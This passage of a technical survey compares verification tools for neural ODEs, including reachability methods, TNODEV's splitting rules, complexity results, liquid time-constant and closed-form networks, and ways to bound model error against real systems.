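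Flow\* ran on the cartpole with its polynomial order set to 30, 20 and 8 for the three horizons. With twelve states, a full polynomial of order 8 in the starting state and time has 203,490 coefficients, and one of order 30 has about 37 billion. POLAR had analysed a twelve-state quadrotor with orders 2 to 4, so the timeouts don't show that Taylor models in general fail on this system. JuliaReach also used Taylor models on the nonlinear systems, with an order of 5 in time and 1 in the starting state.

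The cartpole result also weakens the case for sampling. Here JuliaReach covered two seconds 86 times as fast as GoTube. The GoTube developers' own cartpole tests, in which deterministic tools blew up over ten seconds, did not include JuliaReach, so neither comparison shows how it would perform over that longer period.

Another test used six randomly generated GNODEs, each with two nonlinear blocks of two to five states. Run times ranged from 3 to 1,226 seconds and depended much more on the number of states in the ODE blocks than on the number of inputs and outputs.

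### Digit classifiers and NNV 2.0

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues trained six MNIST classifiers. Each has one linear ODE block, so the star-set method is exact inside it. The three fully connected models have blocks of 10 or 16 states. NNVODE proved that between 96% and 100% of 50 sampled images kept their class under every perturbation tested, taking at most about half a second per image.

The three convolutional models have blocks of 676, 1,690 and 2,704 states. When every pixel could change by up to 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, NNVODE proved robustness for 86% of images on the smallest model and all 50 on the other two. The average times were 18, 294 and 1,736 seconds. When only 80 pixels could change, by up to 25.5, it proved robustness for 78% of images on the smallest model and again for all images on the other two.

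These perturbations are small. GAINS, the tool for adaptive solvers described earlier, certified 89.0% of MNIST images when every pixel could change by 25.5, nearly 13 times as much. But the GAINS model was trained to be easy to certify, and its certificate covers the solver rather than the exact flow.

The developers later merged NNVODE into NNV 2.0, a MATLAB verifier for many kinds of network. *Neural ODEs*, a tutorial from VeriVITAL, the group that develops NNV, explains how to wrap a vector field in an ODE layer, set CORA's parameters, and choose between three methods, "direct", "ode45" and "krylov". The "ode45" method shares its name with MATLAB's standard adaptive solver, which estimates its error but does not bound it. NNV3 keeps the neural ODE support from version 2.0. The set types that Tumlin and colleagues add are for video, graphs and perturbed weights, and none of the new benchmarks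 is a neural ODE.

### TNODEV and the refinement loop

NNVODE and NNV 2.0 compute one enclosure of the reachable set per verification query. If the enclosure extends outside the safe set, the result is inconclusive. Sayed and colleagues built TNODEV (June 2026) to handle such cases by splitting the initial set.

The search for counterexamples that TNODEV runs first uses trajectories from the corners, the centre and random points of the initial box. If none of them is unsafe, TNODEV puts the whole box into a queue and repeats three steps:

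1. Take a box from the queue and enclose its reachable set with one run of the mixed-monotone embedding.
2. If the enclosure lies in the safe set, mark the box as proved.
3. If not, cut the box in half along one axis and return both halves to the queue.

The property is proved once the queue is empty. If the tool reaches its iteration or time limit first, it returns UNKNOWN. The boxes are independent, so several processor cores can work on the queue at once.

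On the running example the embedding is exact, so TNODEV would need no splitting to prove x(1) > 0.1. The Lipschitz method from the first section does need splitting, so it illustrates the loop better. Its lower bound is −0.081 on all of [0.4, 0.6] and 0.034 and 0.075 on the two halves, all below 0.1. Of the four quarters, only [0.40, 0.45] fails, with a bound of 0.092, and both of its halves pass. The proof therefore has five final pieces and takes nine enclosures. Every split replaces one box with two, so a proof with m final pieces takes 2m − 1 enclosures.

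The choice of axis matters more as the number of states grows. TNODEV offers three rules:

- **Naive:** cut the longest side of the box.
- **Most-sensitive-input-radius (MSIR):** multiply half the length of each side by the largest effect, in absolute value, that this state can have on any state's rate of change, and cut the side with the largest product. The effects come from bounds on the Jacobian, so the rule needs no further enclosures.
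- **Interval-norm-gradient (ING):** shift the box slightly along each axis in turn, recompute the enclosure, and cut the axis along which the total width of the enclosure changed most. With n states, each decision takes n more enclosures.

Sayed and colleagues tested the rules on six problems, with a limit of 5,000 iterations and two hours. Two of the six are cruise control problems with a neural controller and a learned model of the cars.

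| Problem | States | Naive | MSIR | ING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, linear | 2 | 31 iterations, 6.8 s | 29 iterations, 6.5 s | UNKNOWN after 5,000 |
| Spiral, tanh | 2 | 5 iterations, 15.6 s | 3 iterations, 10.8 s | 11 iterations, 47 s |
| Attractor | 5 | 17 iterations, 54 s | 9 iterations, 35 s | 3 iterations, 54 s |
| Cartpole | 12 | 2,037 iterations, 2.7 min | 63 iterations, 56 s | UNKNOWN after 5,000 |
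| Cruise control, linear | 8 | 15 iterations, 4.8 min | 7 iterations, 2.7 min | UNKNOWN after 2 h |
| Cruise control, tanh | 8 | 41 iterations, 20 min | 37 iterations, 30 min | UNKNOWN after 2 h |

Of the 18 runs, 14 ended in a proof, and all four failures came from ING. MSIR helped most on the cartpole, whose initial box has twelve equally long sides, which gives the naive rule no basis for choosing among them. The naive rule finished with 1,019 pieces, close to the 1,024 produced by halving ten of the sides once each, while MSIR needed 32. MSIR reduced running time much less than it reduced the number of iterations, and on the second cruise control problem it was slower than the naive rule.

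Sayed and colleagues attribute ING's failures on the larger problems to the extra enclosures, but that cannot be the main reason on the cartpole, where ING used all 5,000 iterations in 54 minutes without proving a single piece. A better explanation is that ING measures how the enclosure changes when the box moves, whereas a cut makes the box smaller. For a linear vector field, the width of the embedding's enclosure depends only on the size of the box, so every difference that ING computes is zero apart from numerical error, and the choice of axis is arbitrary. The linear spiral fits this explanation exactly. The cartpole nearly does, because its sides extend only 0.0001 from the centre, where the vector field is almost linear.

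The number of properties a tool proves also depends on who sets the problems. Sayed and colleagues chose the safe sets for the spirals themselves. They also widened the range of speeds for cruise control, because a single enclosure was enough to prove the property over the original range. All six properties are true, so none of the 18 runs tested the search for counterexamples.

### Speed against tightness

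One TNODEV embedding run took 0.30 seconds on the tanh spiral, compared with 4.2 for NNV 2.0 and 25 for CORA. On the attractor, the times were 0.32, 2.2 and 12.3 seconds. Measured by the side of a cube with the same volume, CORA's enclosures were narrower than TNODEV's on both systems, while NNV 2.0's was 4 times narrower on the spiral but 1.3 times wider on the attractor.

The volumes for the two zonotope-based tools are not quite comparable, because CORA's is measured on the zonotope itself and NNV 2.0's on a box around its set. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, NNVODE passes nonlinear blocks to CORA. If NNV 2.0 still does the same, the gap between the two tools comes from their settings and from how their volumes were measured, rather than from one tool using a better kind of set.

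### Why boxes lose on linear blocks

Sayed and colleagues also ran TNODEV on two of the convolutional MNIST classifiers. TNODEV cannot analyse ordinary layers, so they used NNV 2.0 for everything outside the ODE block. They first tried the embedding on the block, but it verified no images when every pixel could change, and each proof took about 26 minutes when only one pixel could change. They then replaced the embedding with the matrix exponential that NNV 2.0 also uses, but applied it to boxes instead of star sets.

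This version proved 29 of 50 images robust with 676 states in the block and 30 of 50 with 1,690 states, compared with 49 and 50 for NNV 2.0. TNODEV can turn the incoming star set into a box in two ways. The fast mode drops the star set's constraints, while the tighter mode uses them to find the tightest box by solving linear programs. Both modes proved the same number of images robust. The fast mode took 2.2 seconds per image on the smaller network and 0.83 seconds on the larger one, 5 and 200 times as fast as NNV 2.0. The tighter mode was about half as fast as NNV 2.0 on the smaller network.

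The loss comes from what happens after the block. Suppose the block maps x to Mx + c, and the last layer compares two classes through the difference ℓ·x, where ℓ is a list of weights. If input j can vary over a range of width wⱼ, then the true range of the difference has width

Σⱼ |Σᵢ ℓᵢ Mᵢⱼ| wⱼ.

Positive and negative effects of the same input cancel inside the absolute value. A box stores a separate range for each state, so the last layer has to treat the states as independent, and the width becomes

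Σⱼ Σᵢ |ℓᵢ Mᵢⱼ| wⱼ,

with no cancellation. In the two-state example from the section on zonotopes, the two formulas give 2 and 6 for the same difference of scores, which is why the box could not settle the class there. The classifiers' blocks have hundreds of states that depend on the same pixels, so the box misses far more cancellation.

Sayed and colleagues describe the problem as a widening of the box, whose total width grows about sevenfold on the smaller network and eightfold on the larger one. A better way of computing boxes would not remove this growth, because the box is already the tightest one around the image of the incoming box.

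These counts are for changes of up to half a grey level per pixel, a range that contains no other 8-bit image because such images store whole grey levels. At one full grey level, TNODEV verified one image out of 50 on each network, while Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had verified 96% and 100% on their samples. Sayed and colleagues recommend NNV 2.0 for such models. They used no refinement on this benchmark. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so refinement would need a rule for choosing a few pixels to split.

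### ModelVerification.jl and the verification competition

*ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024), a Julia toolbox with a refinement loop, listed neural ODEs among its supported models before TNODEV appeared. It lets a user combine a search order, a splitting rule and a method for propagating sets. Its example code verifies a neural ODE with Taylor models over one unit of time, bisecting the initial box and allowing up to ten iterations. Sayed and colleagues nevertheless list the toolbox as having no refinement for neural ODEs.

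It is unclear whether the loop works well on neural ODEs. Wei and colleagues report experiments only on residual networks and small collision-avoidance networks. The toolbox's documentation lists seven solvers, but not the Taylor method for neural ODEs. The page is marked as under construction, so the list may be incomplete. TNODEV's claim to be first therefore depends more on its published results than on its design.

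Verifiers for ordinary neural networks compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists thirteen tools. A verifier that combines CROWN's linear bounds with splitting came first, NNV fifth and CORA sixth. The organisers supply every network in ONNX, a standard format that describes a network as a graph of operations. A neural ODE with a fixed-step solver could be unrolled into such a graph, but the rankings mainly reflect how tools handle ordinary layers and are weak evidence of how well they enclose a flow.

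VNN-COMP has a rule for settling disputes between tools that would also be useful for neural ODEs. Disputes matter because a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if the input violates the property, with no numerical tolerance, when run through one fixed version of the ONNX software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle what the ideal network would do.

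For a neural ODE, the reference would have to include the solver. TNODEV computes its counterexample trajectories numerically, so a FALSIFIED verdict could be wrong, although Sayed and colleagues call it conclusive because it comes with an explicit trajectory. For the running example, a falsifier that used four Euler steps would wrongly reject x(1) > 0.14, which holds for the exact flow. An accurate solver makes such an error unlikely unless the apparent violation is very small, and a validated solver could rule it out.

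### What the benchmarks cover

The nonlinear problems in these comparisons have between 2 and 12 states, and the largest ones are easier than their size suggests. The first two columns of the attractor's weight matrix are zero, so its first two states affect only their own tiny decay, and the nonlinear dynamics involve only three states. The cartpole's vector field combines a recurrent network with known physical equations, and its initial set is very small.

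The classifiers have up to 2,704 states, but their ODE blocks are linear. A linear block is equivalent to one ordinary layer, so these tests measure how well a tool handles large layers, not how well it encloses a nonlinear flow. Sayed and colleagues omit GAINS from their list of existing tools, although it certified image classifiers with nonlinear ODE blocks.

Newer tools haven't yet closed the gap. Shen and Chou used DiffReach on a 72-state system, but it was made up of quadrotors with known equations. Nobody seems to have run DiffReach, NNV 2.0 and TNODEV on the same neural ODEs. The suite would benefit from a trained tanh vector field with 20 to 50 strongly coupled states and a fixed time horizon. Every tool could attempt a problem of that size, and it would still be large enough to show which methods depend on splitting.

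### Why refinement cannot promise an answer

If a property holds with some margin and the enclosures tighten as the boxes shrink, refinement eventually proves the property, but it may need an impractical number of boxes. TNODEV's budget of 5,000 enclosures allows a proof with at most 2,500 boxes, and splitting each of the cartpole's twelve axes once already gives 4,096.

Without a margin, the loop may never finish. In the running example, the smallest final state comes from the starting point 0.4. If the property requires x(1) to be at least exactly that smallest value, the property is true, but any enclosure with slack extends below the limit for every box that contains 0.4, however small the box is. The loop can also fail on a false property, because TNODEV searches for counterexamples only once, at the start. If the samples miss a tiny region of unsafe starting points, splitting cannot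 prove the property, and the loop runs until it returns UNKNOWN.

A better loop could remove some of these failures, for instance by simulating a few trajectories in every new box. But there are limits that no algorithm can avoid. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026) considers neural ODEs with five states and a piecewise-affine vector field, meaning one made of linear pieces, as a ReLU network is. The question is whether any starting point in a given region leads the discretised trajectory into a target region within T steps. If the target is the unsafe region, this is the question that a safety verifier has to answer. Its difficulty depends on how the problem states the time limit:

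- **T as a row of tally marks.** The problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check once someone has found it, but no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.
- **T as a binary number.** The problem is NEXP-complete. Twenty binary digits are enough to write a limit of a million steps, so a short problem statement can describe a very long computation. Complexity theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for problems of this kind.
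- **No limit.** The problem is undecidable. An exhaustive search will eventually find an unsafe trajectory if there is one, but no algorithm can confirm safety in every case where the system is safe.

The proof uses a small network to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's tape, a string of zeros and ones, as a single number in base 4. The digit 1 stands for zero and the digit 3 for one, so the string 01 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. For an infinite tape, a leading 1 gives a number between 1/3 and 1/2, and a leading 3 gives one between 5/6 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous network read the first digit.

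A verifier must cover a whole region of starting points, and most numbers in that region are not valid codes. The network therefore has a fourth value that starts at zero and rises permanently once the machine reads an invalid digit. The target region requires this value to be zero, so a trajectory can reach the target only if it represents a valid computation that ends in acceptance. Deciding whether such a trajectory exists is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

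The proof converts the network into a neural ODE by treating each layer as one step of a splitting method, a solver that divides the vector field into two parts and follows them one after the other. The conversion needs leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, and this adds the fifth state.

The theorem covers the discretised equation, with steps of length 1 and a vector field that changes from step to step. It is not known whether the exact flow of a piecewise-affine neural ODE can be this hard to analyse, or whether the theorem extends to tanh vector fields. *Iterated Narrow Networks* presents the theorem as the reason complete verifiers slow down sharply with integration time. The proof does not establish this, because it uses networks built to imitate a computer and does not show that trained models behave like them.

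The undecidable case does not arise in the benchmarks above because they all have a fixed final time. But a verifier that must stop within a set budget must still be able to return UNKNOWN, whichever splitting rule it uses.

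## Liquid time-constant and closed-form continuous-time networks

The liquid time-constant (LTC) network is a neural ODE with extra structure. Researchers have used it to steer cars and balance poles. Its structure gives bounds on the state in advance, which helps a verifier, but it also makes the vector field harder to analyze by multiplying the state by a neural network's output. A later variant, the closed-form continuous-time (CfC) network, can be evaluated without solving a differential equation.

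### The LTC equation

The older continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) obeys x' = −x/τ + f(x, I), where I is an input such as a sensor reading and f is a neural network. The term −x/τ pulls each neuron back towards zero, and the time constant τ sets how quickly. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, replaced f with f·(A − x), where A is a learned vector. Collecting the terms in x gives

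x' = −(1/τ + f(x, I)) x + f(x, I) A,

with every product taken neuron by neuron. The form resembles models of neurons in small animals, where the current through a synapse depends on how far the neuron's potential is from a fixed threshold.

The factor in front of x is the rate at which a neuron forgets its past, and its inverse is the neuron's effective time constant:

τ_sys = τ / (1 + τ f).

The time constant depends on the input because f does, which is why these networks are called "liquid". With τ = 1, a neuron loses 63% of a disturbance in about one unit of time when f is near 0, and in about half that time when f is near 1. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, places LTCs between CT-RNNs and general neural ODEs in expressiveness.

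### Bounds on the state and the time constant

If f lies between 0 and W, the formula for τ_sys immediately gives

τ / (1 + τW) ≤ τ_sys ≤ τ.

The state equation can be written as x' = −x/τ + f·(A − x). Suppose A is positive. At x = A the second term vanishes and the first is negative, so x cannot rise above A. At x = 0 the first term vanishes and the second is not negative, so x cannot fall below 0. By Nagumo's theorem, the interval [0, A] is therefore forward invariant. For negative A the interval is [A, 0]. If each incoming connection has its own A, the invariant interval is the smallest one containing 0 and all of these values. The bound holds however large the input becomes. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018) had already proved bounds of this kind for a more detailed neuron model.

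Both bounds depend on the choice of f. The proofs of Hasani and colleagues assume a sigmoid between 0 and 1 and positive weights, but the paper also lists tanh as an example of f, and tanh can be negative. With τ = 2 and an input that holds f near −1, the equation becomes roughly x' = x/2 − A, and any state above 2A grows without limit. The state bound holds for ReLU because ReLU is never negative, but the time constant then has no positive lower bound. *Liquid-Graph Time-Constant Network for Multi-Agent Systems Control* (2024) uses ReLU and proves, under sign conditions on some of the weights, that states starting in [−1, 1] stay there.

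The state bound also carries over to the solver designed for LTCs. One step of length h of this "fused" solver is

x_next = (x + h f A) / (1 + h (1/τ + f)).

This is a weighted average of x, A and 0, with weights 1, hf and h/τ, so the result stays in the interval for every step length. An explicit Euler step is such an average only if h is at most τ_sys, and a step no longer than the lower bound on τ_sys is always short enough.

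### A rough enclosure for free

If an LTC has f ≥ 0 and the initial set lies inside its invariant box, a flowpipe method can use that box as the rough region at every step instead of guessing and testing one.

For a single neuron with τ = 1, A = 1, f = sigmoid(x) and the running example's initial interval x(0) ∈ [0.4, 0.6], the invariant interval is [0, 1]. The Picard test on the same interval passes only for steps up to 0.4, because it allows for the neuron moving at its fastest speed for the whole step.

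For x in [0, 1], f lies between 0.5 and 0.731. Since A − x is never negative there, x' does not decrease as f increases. Fixing f at 0.5 and starting from 0.4 therefore gives a lower bound on x, and fixing f at 0.731 and starting from 0.6 gives an upper bound. Both bounds are exponentials in t, and at t = 1 they give [0.348, 0.454]. They also keep x between 0.348 and 0.6 for all t in [0, 1], which narrows f to between 0.586 and 0.646. A second pass with this range gives [0.376, 0.432], while the exact reachable set is [0.378, 0.424].

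Two passes thus covered a whole unit of time without dividing it into shorter steps. This matters because Hasani and colleagues describe the LTC equation as stiff, meaning that some neurons change much faster than others. Explicit solvers and flowpipes that expand the solution as a polynomial in time then need very short steps, but the exponentials do not.

The box also bounds the Jacobian. If f is a single sigmoid layer with weights w, the influence of neuron j on neuron i is (Aᵢ − xᵢ) · s · wᵢⱼ, where s is the slope of the sigmoid, at most 1/4. Inside the box, |Aᵢ − xᵢ| is at most |Aᵢ|. The logarithmic norm in the infinity norm is therefore negative if every neuron satisfies

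|Aᵢ| · Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| < 4/τᵢ.

When the condition holds, two trajectories that receive the same input converge. The one-neuron example meets it, since 1 is less than 4. In a large network with strong recurrent weights, the sum over j will often be too big to meet the condition.

The sign of Aᵢ − xᵢ is also constant inside the box, so each influence keeps one sign. A mixed-monotone embedding of such a network needs no correction terms, though its boxes can still overestimate the reachable set because of the wrapping effect.

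### The product of f and x

Most network verifiers are designed for weighted sums followed by functions of one variable, but the LTC equation multiplies two quantities, f and x, that both depend on the state.

Interval bounds depend on how the equation is written. For the one-neuron example on [0.4, 0.6], the true range of x' is [−0.342, −0.041]. In the original form, f appears twice, and interval arithmetic gives [−0.389, 0.006], which is too loose to determine whether x is increasing or decreasing. The grouped form −x + f·(1 − x) gives [−0.361, −0.013], so x is decreasing.

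Linear bounds have to replace the product with a plane. If f is at least f₁ and x is at least x₁, then

f x ≥ f₁ x + x₁ f − f₁ x₁,

because the difference between the two sides is (f − f₁)(x − x₁), which is not negative. Three similar planes complete the set of bounds. The largest gap under one plane is the width of f times the width of x. On the free interval [0, 1] that is 0.23, and on [0.4, 0.6] it is 0.009. The invariant box is therefore a good region to start from but a poor one to linearise over, and a verifier should shrink it first.

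Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can be multiplied without this loss until high-degree terms have to be dropped. Ordinary zonotopes and star sets need the planes or a similar relaxation. Each neuron adds one product per evaluation of f, and any error from that product adds to the error from the activation functions.

### From the LTC to the CfC

Solving an LTC numerically takes many evaluations of f. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, looked for a formula instead. For one neuron with one input and no connection to itself, they propose

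x(t) ≈ (x(0) − A) · e^(−[1/τ + f(I(t))] t) · f(−I(t)) + A.

They then changed this formula to make it trainable. The exponential drives the state to A so quickly that training gradients vanish, so they replaced it with a sigmoid σ, which falls more gently. They replaced the constants with two networks, g and h, and added a second gate to balance the first. The result is the CfC update:

x(t) = σ(−f t) · g + (1 − σ(−f t)) · h.

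Here f, g and h are networks that share their first layers and take the input and previous hidden state, and t is the time the update covers. For a positive f, the output moves away from g and towards h as t grows.

The CfC needs no solver. On a test of predicting the motion of a simulated walking robot from irregularly timed data, it had a mean squared error of 0.643 and took 0.08 minutes per training epoch, compared with 0.662 and 0.78 minutes for the LTC.

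### How far apart the two models are

Hasani and colleagues prove that the error of the closed-form formula is at most

|x(0) − A| · e^(−t/τ),

and that no smaller bound of this kind holds for all inputs. The formula reads only the latest input and treats it as if it had applied all along. An input that keeps f near 0 until the last moment and then switches it to nearly 1 comes as close as one likes to the full error.

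This theorem has a narrower scope than it may seem. Its proof multiplies A by 1/τ + f to obtain a simple solution, whereas the LTC equation multiplies A by f alone. Under a constant input, the original neuron approaches f A / (1/τ + f), while the altered neuron and the formula both approach A.

With τ = 1, A = 1, x(0) = 0.5 and a constant input for which f = 0.6, the state at t = 1 is 0.400 under the original LTC, 0.899 under the altered equation and 0.960 under the closed-form formula. The theorem allows an error of 0.184, which is enough to cover the difference between the formula and the altered equation, but the formula differs from the original LTC by 0.56. A property proved for the LTC, such as ending below 0.5, can therefore fail for its closed form.

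Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that the extra constant "may appear to profoundly alter the dynamics" but report that it matters little in their experiments. They put the trained parameters of a driving network with 19 neurons and 253 synapses into the formula and replayed recorded test drives. The output neuron's mean squared error was 0.006, a typical error of about 0.08. Because this is an average over recorded inputs, it doesn't limit the error at any one moment. The theorem also covers only a single neuron, and in a network each neuron's error feeds into others.

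A trained CfC usually doesn't approximate any particular LTC, because it has its own networks g and h and its own weights. It also isn't the flow map of any differential equation. At t = 0, a flow map must return the initial state, but the CfC returns the average of g and h because its gate is 1/2.

Transferring a proof from an LTC to a CfC requires a bound on the difference between their outputs for every allowed input sequence, and no such bound is known for trained networks. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, a later recursive algorithm evaluates an exact closed form of the LTC to any chosen precision. This algorithm could give verifiers a better reference than the 2022 formula, but it does not cover trained CfCs.

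### Verifying a CfC

A verifier can treat a CfC as a recurrent network that multiplies some of its internal values together. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) drops the time variable and treats f as a gate. Unrolling the network over 50 readings gives a chain of 50 copies of the update, which a layer-by-layer verifier can bound if it supports multiplication. The analysis doesn't need to account for solver error or enclose a trajectory between readings.

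Methods that rely on a flow do not apply to closed-form continuous-time networks (CfCs). Hasani and colleagues note that a CfC need not be invertible, so propagating only the boundary of the initial set would be unsound. A Lyapunov argument has to compare the function V before and after each update, because a CfC has no vector field from which to compute V'.

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on the closed-form continuous-time update σ·g + (1 − σ)·h if it treats the gates σ and 1 − σ as unrelated. Suppose g and h both lie in [0.4, 0.6] and σ lies in [0.2, 0.8]. The output is a weighted average of g and h, so it also lies in [0.4, 0.6], but interval arithmetic gives [0.16, 0.96]. Rewriting the update as h + σ·(g − h) leaves one gate and narrows the interval to [0.24, 0.76]. The averaging also keeps the state between −1 and 1 for any gate value if g and h both end in tanh.

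The explicit time in a CfC helps when readings can arrive early or late, because a verifier can treat t as another uncertain input. It must then handle one more product, f·t. With an LTC, the integration time itself would vary.

Hasani and colleagues leave open whether the differential equation or the closed form is easier to verify. For a short sequence, the CfC looks easier because it unrolls into a finite network. Over a long sequence, its bounds can widen with each unrolled copy, while the LTC's differential equation can be tested for invariance and contraction, which give guarantees for unlimited time.

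### What has been verified

The main experiments are the GoTube runs by Gruenbacher and colleagues, which provide only a statistical guarantee. The table supplements the short cart-pole runs described earlier with volumes from longer cart-pole runs and three more CT-RNN systems. Volumes are averaged along the tube. Every deterministic tool except LRT-NG failed on all of these systems.

| System | Horizon | GoTube volume | LRT-NG volume |
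|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, LTC | 0.35 s | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ |
| Cart-pole, LTC | 10 s | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ | blew up |
| Cart-pole, CT-RNN | 1 s | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Cart-pole, CT-RNN | 10 s | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | blew up |
| Unstable linear system, CT-RNN | 10 s | 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ | failed |
| Pendulum, CT-RNN | 10 s | 2.4 × 10⁻¹² | failed |
| Oscillating CT-RNN, 16 states | 2 s | see below | failed |

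If the CT-RNN cart-pole has twelve states, like the version in the NNVODE comparison, the increase in volume from 1 to 10 seconds makes the tube about 15 times as wide along each axis.

The result for the 16-state network, the largest in these experiments, is unclear because the paper gives a volume of 2.1 × 10⁻³ in the text and 2.1 × 10⁻³⁸ in a figure caption. A ball with the first volume has a radius of about 0.75, which would be a loose bound for a network whose states are of order 1. A ball with the second volume has a radius of about 0.005.

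JuliaReach and NNVODE later enclosed the reachable states of the CT-RNN cart-pole for 2 seconds, but the longest deterministic result for the LTC version appears to be LRT-NG's 0.35 seconds.

Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, enforce output requirements instead of checking them afterwards. They use barrier functions to turn each requirement into constraints on the model's parameters or inputs, then adjust those parameters or inputs during training and while the model runs. The approach suits liquid networks, whose inputs enter the equation directly. The tests included collision avoidance for vehicles. The guarantee applies only to the adjusted model.

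No deterministic verifier seems to have been demonstrated on an LTC or CfC network of the size used in driving or drone studies. The main obstacle is the camera input rather than the number of neurons. The driving LTC has 19 neurons, only a few more than the systems in the table, and the lane-keeping CfC has about 4,000 trainable parameters in its recurrent part. But both read camera images through a separate perception network, and a closed-loop proof would need a model of how the images change as the car moves. Existing methods could prove the weaker property that, for a fixed recording and a bounded error in each input to the recurrent part, the steering command stays within a given range.

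## When the neural ODE stands in for a real system

When a neural ODE x' = f(x) models a car or a robot arm, the goal is to show that the real car or arm is safe, but a proof about the ODE covers only the model.

Training makes a neural ODE accurate on average, but *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) points out that this does not bound how far the real system can deviate from the model. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that predicts 50 future states of a two-state system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, a typical error of about 0.045. An exhaustive check still found two starting states from which some predictions were off by more than 0.1. Both were near a corner of the region checked, where training data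 tend to be sparse. The check confirmed the 0.1 bound on 99.03% of the region.

### Model error as a bounded disturbance

Write the real system as

x' = f(x) + w,

where f is the learned vector field and w is the real velocity minus the learned one. Any system with the same state variables fits this form, since w can be anything. The real assumption is the bound ‖w‖ ≤ ε, which has to hold at every state in some region.

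Start the real system and the model from the same state, and let D(t) be the distance between them at time t. Without w, two trajectories separate at a relative rate of at most c, where c is a Lipschitz constant of f or an upper bound on its logarithmic norm. The disturbance adds at most ε per unit of time, so

D' ≤ cD + ε, with D(0) = 0.

Solving this with an equals sign gives the largest possible distance:

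D(t) ≤ ε (e^(ct) − 1) / c.

For the running example, x' = −tanh(x) with x(0) in [0.4, 0.6], take ε = 0.01:

| Separation rate c | Error bound at t = 1 | Error bound at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Lipschitz constant) | 0.017 | 220 |
| −0.71 (contraction rate) | 0.0072 | 0.0141 |

The first row's bound is useless at t = 10, since the state never leaves [−0.6, 0.6]. In the second row, old errors shrink as new ones are added, so the bound never exceeds ε/0.71, or about 0.0141. The rate −0.71 is valid only on [−0.6, 0.6], so the real trajectories must stay there too. They do, because the learned velocity at each endpoint points inwards with magnitude 0.537, and w can change it by at most 0.01.

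At t = 1 the model's reachable set is [0.151, 0.232]. Widening it by 0.0072 on each side gives [0.143, 0.239], which proves x(1) > 0.1 for the real system. The proof would still work for any ε up to about 0.07, or 0.029 if the widening were computed with the Lipschitz constant.

Reachability tools can also include w directly. Conservative linearization already adds an unknown input to cover the linearization error, and a larger input covers the model error as well. The mixed-monotone embedding only needs to subtract ε from the velocity of each lower face and add ε to the velocity of each upper face. In the running example, this gives [0.144, 0.239], the exact range for disturbances bounded by ε.

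The bound ε holds only in a certain region, so the tool has to check that the tube of the disturbed model stays strictly inside that region. The real trajectory lies in the tube for as long as the bound applies, so it cannot reach the edge of the region and leave.

Suppose the measurements in the running example come only from states between 0.3 and 0.6. The model's trajectory from 0.4 drops below 0.3 at about t = 0.3. Below 0.3, the real system could fall much faster than the model and be under 0.1 at t = 1, and the measurements would still agree with the model.

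### Proving the bound against known equations

Engineers sometimes know a system's equations but cannot verify them with existing tools. A neural ODE can then serve as a simpler copy, and a program can prove ε because both vector fields are explicit formulas. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, do this in a loop:

1. Train a small ReLU network to match the true vector field at sampled states.
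2. Run an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, to look for a state in the region where the network is off by more than ε.
3. If the solver finds one, add that state and some neighbours to the training data and return to step 1. If it proves that none exists, stop.

Proving that the real system is safe then requires no formula for how errors grow. Along any true trajectory in the region, w can be defined at each moment as the true velocity minus the network's output. The size of w never exceeds ε, so the trajectory is also a trajectory of the disturbed neural ODE. If no trajectory of the disturbed neural ODE reaches an unsafe state, no true one does either. The argument doesn't require the true vector field to be Lipschitz.

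A ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons are active. To verify the disturbed neural ODE, Abate and colleagues therefore convert it into a set of linear systems with rules for switching between them, which the reachability tool SpaceEx can analyse. Two layers of 14 neurons have about 268 million possible on/off patterns, but only 12 occurred in the region for one of the test systems. A tree search finds these without trying all the others.

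They compared the whole procedure with Flow\* on systems with one to three states. The times below include training and certification.

| System | Time horizon | Flow\* | Neural abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.5 | 1.3 s | 215 s |
| Steam governor | 2.0 | 62 s | 219 s |
| Exponential | 1.0 | blew up (1,034 s) | 308 s |
| Water tank | 2.0 | no result | 49 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 1.4 | no result | 19 s |
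| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 1.5 | no result | 59 s |

The last three systems contain square or cube roots whose slope is infinite at zero, and their initial sets include zero. Flow\* needs derivatives, so it cannot handle these systems. Flow\* was faster than the neural method on the two systems it solved. Most of the neural method's time on the first three systems went into the SMT solver. For the jet engine, the SMT solver took 194 of the 215 seconds and SpaceEx took 1.8.

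Mathiesen and colleagues remove this bottleneck. They divide the region into boxes and, in each box, replace the true vector field with a first-order Taylor expansion plus an interval for the remainder. The network verifier Marabou then only has to compare a network with a linear function. If Marabou finds a state where the bound seems to fail, the method evaluates the true vector field there. If the violation is real, the method records it; otherwise, it splits the box. It also checks each component of the vector field separately, so a component with a linear equation needs no splitting.

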